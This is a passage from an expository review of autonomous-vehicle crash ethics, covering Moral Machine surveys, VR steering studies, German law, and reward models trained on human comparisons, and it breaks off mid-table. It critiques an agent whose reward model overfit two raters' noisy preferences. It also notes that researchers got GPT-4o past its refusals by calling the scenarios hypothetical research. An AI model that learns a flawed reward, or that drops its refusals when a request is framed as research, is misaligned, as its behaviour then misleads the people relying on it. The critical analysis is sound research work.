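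The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern visitors also cared less about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally.

Some of the variation correlates with economic and legal conditions, though the researchers do not claim to know the causes. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to spare the executive over the homeless person. These differences complicate the idea of a single training signal. A car trained on the pooled answers would follow an average dominated by the countries with the most visitors, since the numbers per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

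The visitors were also self-selected. Most of those who filled in the optional questionnaire were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever else is unusual about people who choose to play a game about fatal crashes. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

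### Approving of a car and buying it

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a car or choosing one for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents about cars that minimise casualties even when that kills their own passengers.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey of 451 people, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

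People were much less willing to buy a casualty-minimising car than to call its choices moral. In a third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some versions a family member. On average they still rated sacrificing the car's passengers as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a casualty-minimising car was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In a fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

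Bonnefon and colleagues describe the choice of which self-driving car to buy as a social dilemma. Everyone on the road is safer if other people's cars minimise casualties, but each buyer is safer still in a car that puts its own passengers first. If both kinds are on sale, few people will buy the car that minimises casualties, even though most would prefer that everyone did.

A government could end the free-riding by requiring casualty-minimising cars, but participants disliked that too. In the last survey, which had 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the rule might increase deaths overall. If self-driving cars prevent most ordinary crashes, delaying their adoption could cause more deaths than the rule prevents in rare dilemmas.

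The conclusion depends on whether people's answers predict what they would buy, and they may not. Respondents rated their inclination towards a product that almost nobody could buy in 2015. They did so immediately after being asked to picture their own death, or their child's, whereas a real buyer would also be thinking about price and convenience. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

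Asking people "Which action is more moral?" gives different training labels for the same crash than asking "Which car would you buy?" A designer has to decide which question to ask before collecting any data, and that choice largely determines whether the car will protect its passengers.

### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine's crash scenes gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this omission produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They added that if the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white characters, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

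Their main study used 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. One group had to choose between two options, such as programming cars to kill children and save the elderly, or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally, and most did. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of the first group saved women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

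In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team argued that the third option was more attractive because the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", the team wrote. Bigman and Gray had tried to deal with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, and the Moral Machine team noted that support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

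The reply also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided on other grounds, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. But the effect would vanish only if nearly everybody did so. Suppose 49 per cent of visitors always spare the young and the other 51 per cent ignore age, so that they spare the young half the time. The young then survive in 74.5 per cent of choices and the old in 25.5 per cent, and the difference is exactly the published effect of 0.49. The average is therefore compatible with a narrow majority who want age left out.

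The Moral Machine team had better evidence in data they had not yet published. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment of both sides. Among 585,531 users, the settings still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, inaction and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The only real reversal was on status, where visitors had favoured executives in the scenes but set the slider to equal treatment.

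The slider results are also not neutral, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices rather than at the midpoint. Visitors who left it roughly there would confirm the original finding. The results look similar for visitors who moved the slider in question, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because even a small nudge counts as a move.

Results from the two methods differ less than the exchange suggests. Neither supports a car that favours women, athletes or executives. The serious disagreement is about age, where the wording of the question probably matters a great deal. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier survey that asked people which of two road-safety measures they would rather spend a given budget on, not whom a car should hit.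 The number of years of life saved influenced their choices more than the number of lives. So concern for the young is not purely an artefact of trolley problems, though wanting to fund safer roads for children is very different from wanting a car to hit a pensioner to save a child.

### Steering in virtual reality

Clicking on a picture is very different from driving, so some researchers have put people in virtual cars. Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people, many of them students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and analysed the choices of 101. Each participant wore a headset and sat in a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road, with obstacles in one or both lanes ahead. They could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake. The 17 kinds of obstacle included objects, animals, people and groups. Fog hid the obstacles until the participant had either four seconds or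 one second to decide.

The researchers tested whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict the choices. Leaving aside any habit of favouring one lane, the chance of sparing obstacle A over obstacle B is

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

where v is the value of the obstacle. With four seconds to decide, the data gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 implies a 65.5 per cent chance of sparing the boy. The model predicted 91.6 per cent of all choices made in four seconds and 80.8 per cent of those made in one.

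Those numbers would be convenient as rewards, but the high accuracy is little evidence about choices between people, because many of the pairs were easy, such as a person against an inanimate object. A cruder model, which gave all single humans the same value and all single animals another, predicted 91.2 per cent of the four-second choices, so distinguishing a boy from a man added almost nothing to the accuracy. The experiment could not have measured such distinctions well, since it had 153 possible pairs and only 909 trials at each speed, or about six per pair.

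Time pressure made people less consistent. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of trials with four seconds to decide and in 12 per cent with one second. These were almost certainly slips, and not all of them were failures to react in time, because people sometimes swerved into the obstacle's lane. With four seconds, participants also showed a small omission bias, meaning they favoured staying in their lane. The model's formula predicts that they would stay about 62 per cent of the time if the two obstacles had equal value. The bias disappeared with one second. Sütfeld and colleagues take the errors as an argument for letting algorithms decide. The errors also suggest that split-second human reactions would make poor training labels, since roughly one in eight might not reflect what the driver wanted to do.

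Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar set-up to examine choices involving the number of people at risk, pavements and self-sacrifice. They analysed data from 189 people with an average age of 24. The car moved at a constant 36 kilometres per hour, and participants had four seconds to pick a lane.

Nearly everyone spared the larger group. With one adult in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 participants hit the two. Twelve hit the larger group when it had four people, and 7 did when it had six. Participants also tended to spare the younger figure. To check whether they were just avoiding smaller figures, the researchers included kneeling adults as tall as the child, and participants still spared the child more often. Height did have some influence, because participants hit standing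 adults more often than kneeling ones.

A pavement made surprisingly little difference to participants' choices. Most drove onto it and hit the one person there to save two or more people on the road, and they did so more consistently when the group had at least three people. In another scene, participants could avoid a group only by driving off a cliff. The best-fitting threshold for consistent self-sacrifice was between four and five people, although about half were willing to sacrifice themselves from the start.

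Despite the paper's title, these results do not show that the participants were utilitarians. Like Foot's tram driver, they would injure somebody whichever way they steered, and Foot's non-utilitarian account also favours hitting fewer people in that situation. Their preference for sparing children is also hard to reconcile with counting each person equally, unless they were counting years of healthy life, as Faulhaber and colleagues suggest.

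The cliff results need even more caution. Driving off a virtual cliff poses no danger to the participant, which may be why these participants seem so much more generous than the buyers in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys. Some participants also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the group instead of over the cliff for that reason, expecting injuries but no deaths. A program trained on his choice would wrongly learn that he valued his own life above several others. Another 15 people did not finish because they felt nauseous or objected to the scenes, so some of those least willing to make such choices are missing from the data.

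Whether virtual reality changes moral choices seems to depend on the dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment with the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which about 10 per cent of people reading a text endorsed pushing the man, while up to 70 per cent of those in virtual reality pushed him. For traffic dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) reports two studies in which choices differed only slightly between virtual reality and written questions. Participants found it easier to imagine themselves in the virtual scenes (rated 5.1 out of 7) than in the written ones (4.2). Written questions, which are cheaper, may therefore be good enough for collecting answers about forced crashes, although realistic graphics do not make the choice itself more realistic.

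### Judging ordinary driving

Participants in all of these studies choose whom to hit. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (2023), Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević instead proposed using virtual reality to show everyday events with lower stakes. They based their approach on the agent-deed-consequence model, which holds that people judge an event by the character or intentions of the person acting, what that person does and what happens as a result.

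An experimental design presented in 2023, without results, varies whether a driver's motive, action and outcome are good or bad. For example, a driver may be rushing an injured passenger to hospital or showing off to friends, she may stop at a red light or run it, and the journey may end safely or in a collision. These options combine into eight versions of the scene, so researchers can measure how much each element changes people's judgement. The Moral Machine cannot separate the elements in this way, because its car has no motives and every outcome is a death. The design would also produce judgements about choices that cars face daily, such as whether to break a minor rule to let an ambulance through.

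### What official rules allow a car to use

Even a stable public preference may be one that a car is not allowed to follow. Awad and colleagues compared their findings with the rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017, which they described at the time as the only official guidelines on the subject. The rules reject several of the attributes that visitors used:

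| Attribute | Moral Machine preference | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans, strongly | Human life comes first |
| Number | The larger group, strongly | Left open |
| Age | The young, strongly | Barred |
| Gender, fitness, social status | Women, the fit, executives | Barred as personal features |
| Legal status | People crossing legally, moderately | Not clearly settled |
| Passenger or pedestrian | Pedestrians, weakly | People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |

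Germany has since put the central prohibition into law. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to permit driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. By contrast, a group of experts advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that dilemmas be handled through principles for sharing risk among road users, and that the inequality between well-protected road users and others be corrected.

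Awad and colleagues argue that the public should still be consulted, because ethicists' solutions are useless if citizens reject them and refuse to buy the cars. They expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not conclude that policymakers must follow the majority, only that they should be ready to explain themselves when they don't. Faulhaber and colleagues worry that copying human behaviour to please customers confuses what people do with what they ought to do. In their study, for example, most participants drove onto the pavement to save a larger group, but a person standing there may well count as uninvolved, in which case the German commission's rules would protect that person.

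Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by ignoring, or never detecting, their age, gender and class. This is easier to guarantee with a written rule than with a trained network, because a network with no input for age could still learn to favour shorter pedestrians if its training labels come from people who spare children.

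## Training experiments in which the reward comes from human judgments

Several groups have trained programs directly on human judgments to avoid having to choose a moral theory first. In the main experiment, by Mbrice and colleagues, the trained agent's choice differed from the casualty-minimising answer in more than half of the test scenes. The researchers concluded that it had learned "human ethics as humans practice it". But the reward model may instead have learned badly from the opinions of two people, which would explain the results at least as well.

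### Turning comparisons into a reward

Mbrice and colleagues chose human feedback because they think a formula such as "minimise casualties" misses the context, duties and emotional responses that people bring to a crash. Their raters only pick the more ethical of two choices, but training the agent requires a numerical reward for every choice it might make.

The reward model supplies that number. Given a scene and an action, it outputs a score R. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the raters' choices:

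P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two actions have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring action 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 per cent of the time. Sütfeld and colleagues used a formula of the same form for the obstacles in their virtual-reality study.

Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. Suppose that, at the intersection with three pedestrians ahead and one cyclist to the left, the untrained network scores swerving left at 0.2 and staying in lane at 0.5. The formula gives a 43 per cent chance that a rater prefers left. If the rater prefers left, the loss is −ln(0.43), or about 0.85, and training adjusts the network to raise the score for left and lower the score for staying. If raters prefer left in three comparisons out of four, the average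 loss is lowest when the score for left exceeds the score for staying by ln 3, or about 1.1.

These scores measure how consistently people choose one outcome over another, not how much worse they think the other is. Raters who would always hit one person rather than three would also always hit one rather than thirty. Both sets of comparisons are equally one-sided, so the network cannot learn from them that the second gap is larger. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make a similar point about choosing patients for kidney transplants. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, they do not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. This matters for a car when outcomes are uncertain, because multiplying such a score by the probability of a collision does not give the expected harm.

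### How the agent was built

The codebook contains rules for composing the 200 scenes and for marking the correct action. One group of coders wrote scenes that varied the number, type and vulnerability of the people in each path. Other coders then applied the rules to each scene. Where their answers differed, the team revised the rules or the scenes and tried again, until the answers were consistent enough. This process checks that people can apply the rules reliably, but not whether they agree with them.

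Mbrice and colleagues trained a reward model on the moral judgments of two people recruited from a general college population. The only requirement was that neither had studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. The researchers asked them which of two choices was more ethically appropriate.

The agent's full reward has three parts:

R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

R_base encodes safety constraints and gives the agent a steady signal before the reward model has learned much. R_learned is the reward model's score, which the program rescales and limits to the range from −3 to 3, so it can raise or lower the total reward by at most 2.1. R_explicit is the hand-coded casualty count or Kantian penalty, and it has no effect in the main experiments, where λ is 0.

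The agent learns from this reward by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. As in the intersection example, an action becomes more probable when its reward is higher than expected. Here, a separate network estimates the expected reward. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one round of learning, which keeps a few unusual rewards from undoing what the agent has learned. A small bonus for varied behaviour discourages the agent from settling on one action too early.

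Training ran for 2 million decisions, or about 12,500 attempts at each of the 160 training scenes if spread evenly. The program updated the reward model only once every 50 PPO iterations, or about 19 times in the whole run if an iteration is one batch of 2,048 decisions. With 32 comparisons per update, the reward model would have processed only about 600 comparisons, including any repeats. Mbrice and colleagues do not report how many comparisons the raters made. They say they originally updated the reward model every 10 iterations but reduced this because it was overfitting, meaning that it was fitting chance features of its small data set.

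### An agent that never swerved left

After training on human feedback, the agent matched the casualty-minimising label in 42.5 per cent of the test scenes, or 17 out of 40. The result looks worse beside some policies that need no training at all. The correct action is to stay in 60 of the 200 scenes, to swerve left in 100 and to swerve right in 40:

| Policy | Agreement with the casualty-minimising labels |
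|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 30% of all 200 scenes |
| Always swerve left | 50% of all 200 scenes |
| Never swerve left, otherwise perfect | 50% of all 200 scenes |
| Agent trained on human feedback | 42.5% of the 40 test scenes |
| Agent trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |

The test used only 40 scenes, so the agent's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 58 per cent, and the gap between its accuracy and that of a car that always swerves left may be due to chance. The agent's choices are more informative than its accuracy. Across all 200 scenes, it either stayed in its lane or swerved right, and never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of them.

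Mbrice and colleagues call this behaviour self-sacrifice. They write that the agent chose it over minimising casualties in about half of the scenes because the raters had rewarded apparent heroism. They also attribute it to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. On their reading, the agent faithfully learned the raters' values, which were not utilitarian.

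### Human ethics or a faulty reward model

Omission bias would make an agent stay in its lane too often. It does not explain why this agent swerved to the right but never to the left, since both swerves are actions.

Mbrice and colleagues do not report the mix of labels among the 40 test scenes, but in a typical split, staying would be correct in about 12 scenes, swerving left in 20 and swerving right in 8. An agent that never swerves left would get all 20 left scenes wrong. To score 17 out of 40, it would have to be right in 17 of the other 20 scenes, including at least 5 of the 8 where swerving right was correct. The agent may therefore have minimised casualties fairly well whenever the answer wasn't "left", so its errors look much more like the result of never swerving left than of a different moral outlook.

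The raters may have disliked swerving left because, where people drive on the right, it often means heading into oncoming traffic, and they wanted to spare the passengers a head-on collision. But that motive would be self-protection, and the researchers report the opposite.

Self-sacrifice is also hard to identify in the experiment. The casualty-minimising label counts only pedestrians. The scene description includes the number of passengers, but the researchers never specify which of the three actions would kill them, so readers can't tell whether a swerve to the right was a sacrifice. The claim that the agent sacrificed itself in about half of the scenes may reflect little more than how many scenes carry each label, since an agent that never swerves left must depart from casualty minimisation in at least 100 of the 200 scenes.

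Mbrice and colleagues give two accounts of the failure that are difficult to reconcile. In a chart caption, they attribute it to "overfitting to human preference noise". The chart shows the reward model's score levelling off while the true casualty-based result keeps getting worse. In their discussion, they present the behaviour as the raters' real moral outlook and deny that it is an artefact of model failure. But if the reward model was fitting noise, the agent learned accidents of a small data set rather than anyone's ethics.

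The agent may stop swerving left altogether even if the raters only slightly preferred staying. If they preferred staying 52 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry difference would be only 0.08, but an agent that maximises reward would still learn to favour staying. After training, the car always takes its most probable action, so a 52–48 split among people can become a 100–0 split in the car. A small error in the reward model would have the same effect.

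The researchers used the Kantian condition to check their software, and the agent learned to stay in its lane every time. But because staying in the lane was always the correct answer, this result does little to rule out a fault in how the software handles left swerves. Mbrice and colleagues also do not explain how the reward in this condition differed from the reward in the utilitarian condition when the explicit moral term was off in both.

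A better control would replace the raters' judgments with comparisons generated from the codebook, in which the action with fewer casualties always wins. The researchers could train the reward model on the same number of these comparisons and see whether the agent swerves left. If it still never did, the raters' judgments would not be the cause. An even simpler check is to count how often the two raters preferred left when swerving left would hit the fewest people. Neither result appears in the paper.

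### What 90.3 per cent measures

The agent performed much better when it was trained directly on the "shaped environment reward" instead of human feedback, reaching a peak accuracy of 90.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the network can learn the casualty rule from 40 numbers, and that the problem arose somewhere between the raters' comparisons and the learned reward. It does not show whether the raters or the reward model caused it.

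No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, since 36 would be 90 per cent and 37 would be 92.5. The same is true of the 160 training scenes and of all 200 scenes together. The figure may be an average over several evaluations, or it may come from the training batches, where 1,849 correct decisions out of 2,048 would round to 90.3 per cent. In that case it describes scenes the agent was practising on, while the 42.5 per cent describes scenes it had never seen. The 90.3 per cent is also the peak of the training curve, so it may overstate the agent's usual accuracy. The improvement is probably real, given its size, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

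Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They state that their findings concern two people's preferences and may not hold for anyone else, and that two raters are a minimal sample for a Bradley-Terry model. They kept no statistics on how well the coders agreed. They also point out that an agent that never swerves left cannot score above 50 per cent on the full set. Given these limitations, their conclusion about human ethics is much too broad.

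By the tests set out at the start, the agent trained on human feedback fails on unseen scenes, at least if the casualty count is the intended standard. It also fails the relevance test under any standard that doesn't treat left and right as morally different. If everything on the two sides of the road were swapped in a scene where the agent swerves right, an agent that responded to the people would swerve left, but this one cannot swerve left.

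### Copying what people usually do

Raters are expensive, and most people already behave decently without being asked for their opinion. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build on that observation. Their designer writes a reward for the task alone, such as driving without collisions. The program then compares the agent's policy with a record of how people behave while pursuing all sorts of goals, and adjusts the reward accordingly:

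| Situation | Adjustment to the reward |
|---|---|
| The agent favours an action that people almost never take | −c_n × D |
| The agent neglects an action that people nearly always take | +c_p × D |
| Anything else | 0 |

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The designer chooses the constants c_n and c_p to set how much each kind of discrepancy matters.

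The experiments with ethics shaping used three small simulated worlds. In one, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room holds 16 babies, five of them crying, and the task reward does not depend on how the robot treats them. There are 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot can usually be considerate without taking a longer one. With ethics shaping, it learned to step around the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated humans did, because it planned its whole route.

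In the other two worlds, the car drives on a road with several lanes. In one, it should avoid wounded cats, which stand in for injured people. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit and did not significantly change collisions with other cars. In the other, the car should pick up elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic, which it does by driving through their positions. With ethics shaping, it rescued more of them but earned slightly less task reward.

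Wu and Lin's experiments had no human participants. Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour with a program that moved at random while obeying rules they had written. In the cat world, the rule was to prioritise avoiding cats over avoiding other cars, which few real drivers would do. The experiments show that an agent can learn a rule from examples of behaviour without being given the rule, but they provide no evidence about what it would learn from real people. The moral content came from the designers, as it did in the experiments with hand-coded theories.

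The method would also have trouble with a forced-choice crash. Its estimate of human behaviour assumes that every situation has a single best action. With Wu and Lin's confidence setting of 0.95, each additional example of one action multiplies its odds against another by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 60 drivers swerve and 40 stay, the odds in favour of swerving are 19²⁰ to 1, so the agent would treat a divided public as unanimous. Records of ordinary driving also contain plenty of information about slowing down near children but almost none about whom to hit. If they contain no driver in a given situation, the formula gives every action the same probability, so no action counts as rare or nearly universal and the adjustment is zero.

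### Recording choices at the wheel

Behzadan and colleagues designed TrolleyMod to record which way people steer in simulated moral dilemmas. They hoped to apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's actions what reward that person seems to be pursuing. A learning agent could then pursue the same reward. Their paper describes only the platform and contains no data from participants. They left the learning to future work.

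The way the platform records choices would limit what any agent could learn from them. When the car hits one of the intended victims, the program saves a description of who was hit and moves on to the next scene. If the driver misses all of them, the program turns the car back to its starting direction and waits for a collision. Because the program does not record these misses and the car has no brake, the recordings cannot show how much people would give up to avoid hitting anyone, which is probably the most important thing a car could learn from them.

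Steering data also reflect both people's values and their mistakes. The car's automatic acceleration forces a quick decision, and in Sütfeld and colleagues' study people with one second to choose sometimes hit the only obstacle in view. An algorithm built on the assumption that people act on their values would classify these collisions as intentional.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

Two raters are too few, and the Moral Machine website offers far more. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of its comparisons, from 1,303,778 voters, to build a system that can choose among any set of crash outcomes. The system scores each outcome, as a reward model does, but it does not use reinforcement learning.

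Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 character types, and how many there are in total. The system gives each voter a weight for every number on the list. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding the results produces that voter's score for the outcome:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃

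The system finds the weights that best explain each voter's answers, using a normal curve instead of the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. It then averages the weights over all the voters. In an emergency, the car would calculate a score for each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where all technical ways of avoiding the dilemma and all legal rules that might settle it have failed.

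Averaging the 1.3 million models in advance is much faster than polling them all when a decision is due in a split second. The researchers prove that, for this kind of model, the highest-scoring outcome is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. They also prove that, under two common voting rules, removing a losing option does not change the winner. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting lacked that property, as the doomsday option showed.

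The system gains this consistency by averaging away real disagreement, representing the public as a single voter whose opinions vary at random around one set of weights. Suppose two voters mildly prefer outcome A, with score differences of 0.7 each, and a third strongly prefers B, with a difference of 2. The average favours B by 0.2, although two of the three would probably vote for A. A large weight partly reflects how consistently someone answered, so the system can give more influence to people who apply simple, rigid rules than to people who judge each case individually.

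This may rarely matter in practice. On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options, and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure only how often the two methods agree, not whether their choices are moral or match what real people would choose. The individual models may themselves be wrong, since the average voter made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights that the system has to estimate for each person.

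Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that this may be too few comparisons. In a test with artificial voters and only 10 features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. They expect much of the individual error to cancel out when the voters' models are averaged. In a related project on distributing donated food, the models predicted about 90 per cent of individual choices. The voters there were staff, volunteers and recipients, and many answered up to 100 questions. This use of the method is more convincing because the voters understood the decision and had a stake in it.

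Adding more voters would not fix the choice of features. The features include gender and occupation, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether these should decide who lives. The features leave out probabilities and degrees of injury because the website's questions did not cover them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to a definition under which one option beats another if a majority prefers it, and the winning option stays the same. But it leaves open how to prevent strategic voting, which would be a serious security problem if answers to an online game controlled real cars.

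### Language models on the same dilemmas

Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they offer a cheaper way to approximate human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave text versions of Moral Machine scenes to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Most judged 10,000 scenes each, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000.

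For each model, Takemoto calculated the average marginal component effects of the nine attributes, such as age and legal status, and measured the distance from the human results:

D = √(sum over the nine attributes of (model's effect − human effect)²)

Larger models tended to be closer to the human answers. The distance was proportional to size raised to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, and the difference was greatest among small models. Release date made no detectable difference, though 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

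The distance measures only how closely a model resembles the average visitor to the Moral Machine website, though Takemoto describes the trend as more reliable moral judgment. In the visitors' average answers, age has an effect of 0.49. A model that refused to consider age would therefore be at least 0.49 away from the human result, and ignoring gender, fitness and social status would increase the distance further. Germany's rules require a car to ignore all of these characteristics. Takemoto acknowledges that the human data come mostly from Western countries and are not a universal moral standard. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows whether the training data included discussions of the Moral Machine's results.

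The trend may not extend beyond these dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short descriptions of moral violations that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. Within each company's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human ratings. Both results can hold because the first concerns choices between victims, while the second covers many kinds of wrongdoing. Together they make it hard to claim that models' moral judgments generally become more human as the models get larger.

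Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a model to have particular values and then tested it on crashes. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, each on 400 worked examples of a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. None of the examples involves a car. In the examples for the "rational" version, the player maximises its own payoff. In those for the "moral" version, the player gives equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if everyone acted the same way, which roughly represents Kant's idea that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow.

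The researchers then put questions from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys to each version 200 times. When one passenger's death would save ten pedestrians, the original model and both trained versions always called the sacrifice moral, compared with about three-quarters of people. They differed more when asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100, while imagining themselves riding with a family member or a coworker:

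| | Casualty-minimising car: family member | Casualty-minimising car: coworker | Protective car: family member | Protective car: coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| "Rational" version | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| "Moral" version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |

The figures for people are averages, and Lu and colleagues read those for the casualty-minimising car off a chart.

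They see the "moral" version's steady answers as a sign that it applies one rule to everybody, and the "rational" version's changeable answers as self-interested responses to personal stakes. The first interpretation is plausible, although the original model was nearly as steady. The second is implausible because a self-interested buyer who will be sitting in the car should want the one that protects its passengers, and the "rational" version gave that car a score of 0 or 1. With a family member aboard, it gave both cars low scores. Its answers about the casualty-minimising car were also unstable. They averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 40.1, which is what 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0 would produce.

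Training on a payoff game changed the model's answers about cars, but not in the direction the payoffs imply. At first the models often refused to answer, so Lu and colleagues had to add an instruction explaining that the scenes were hypothetical research with no real-world harm. They accept that the unanimous support for sacrificing the passenger may come from OpenAI's earlier safety training rather than from their own training examples.

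## Agents trained to limit risk in recorded traffic

A car affects who gets hurt long before a crash becomes unavoidable. When it passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving half a metre away from the cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the passengers'. Some researchers therefore build cars that limit the risk they impose on everyone nearby during normal driving, and leave forced choices aside. Some philosophers also prefer to treat crash ethics as a question about risk.

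### From victims to risk

Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner of this kind in 2023. It scores candidate paths on total risk, the position of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger, and a bound on personal risk. The weights on these considerations can follow regional guidelines. IEAI's *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an announcement from an institute at the Technical University of Munich, reports that in simulation, cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks from a selfish algorithm than from the ethical one. This is expected, since a selfish algorithm isn't designed to protect them, but it confirms that the choice of formula changes who bears the danger.

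Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = P × H

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used this quantity to train an agent, taking their harm formula from Geisslinger and colleagues:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_a))

H lies between 0 and 1, and c₀, c₁ and c_a are empirical coefficients. Δv is the effective collision speed, which is roughly how much a road user's speed changes in the crash. For road user A, hit by road user B, it is:

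Δv_A = (m_B / (m_A + m_B)) × (relative speed of A and B)

where m is mass. The lighter party therefore bears most of the change. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg. The harm values in this table use invented coefficients, with c₀ − c_a = 4 and c₁ = 0.4, to show how the formula behaves:

| | Change of speed | Harm |
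|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, car at 10 m/s | 10 × 1,500/1,575 = 9.52 m/s | 0.45 |
| Car, at 10 m/s | 10 × 75/1,575 = 0.48 m/s | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian, car at 5 m/s | 5 × 1,500/1,575 = 4.76 m/s | 0.11 |

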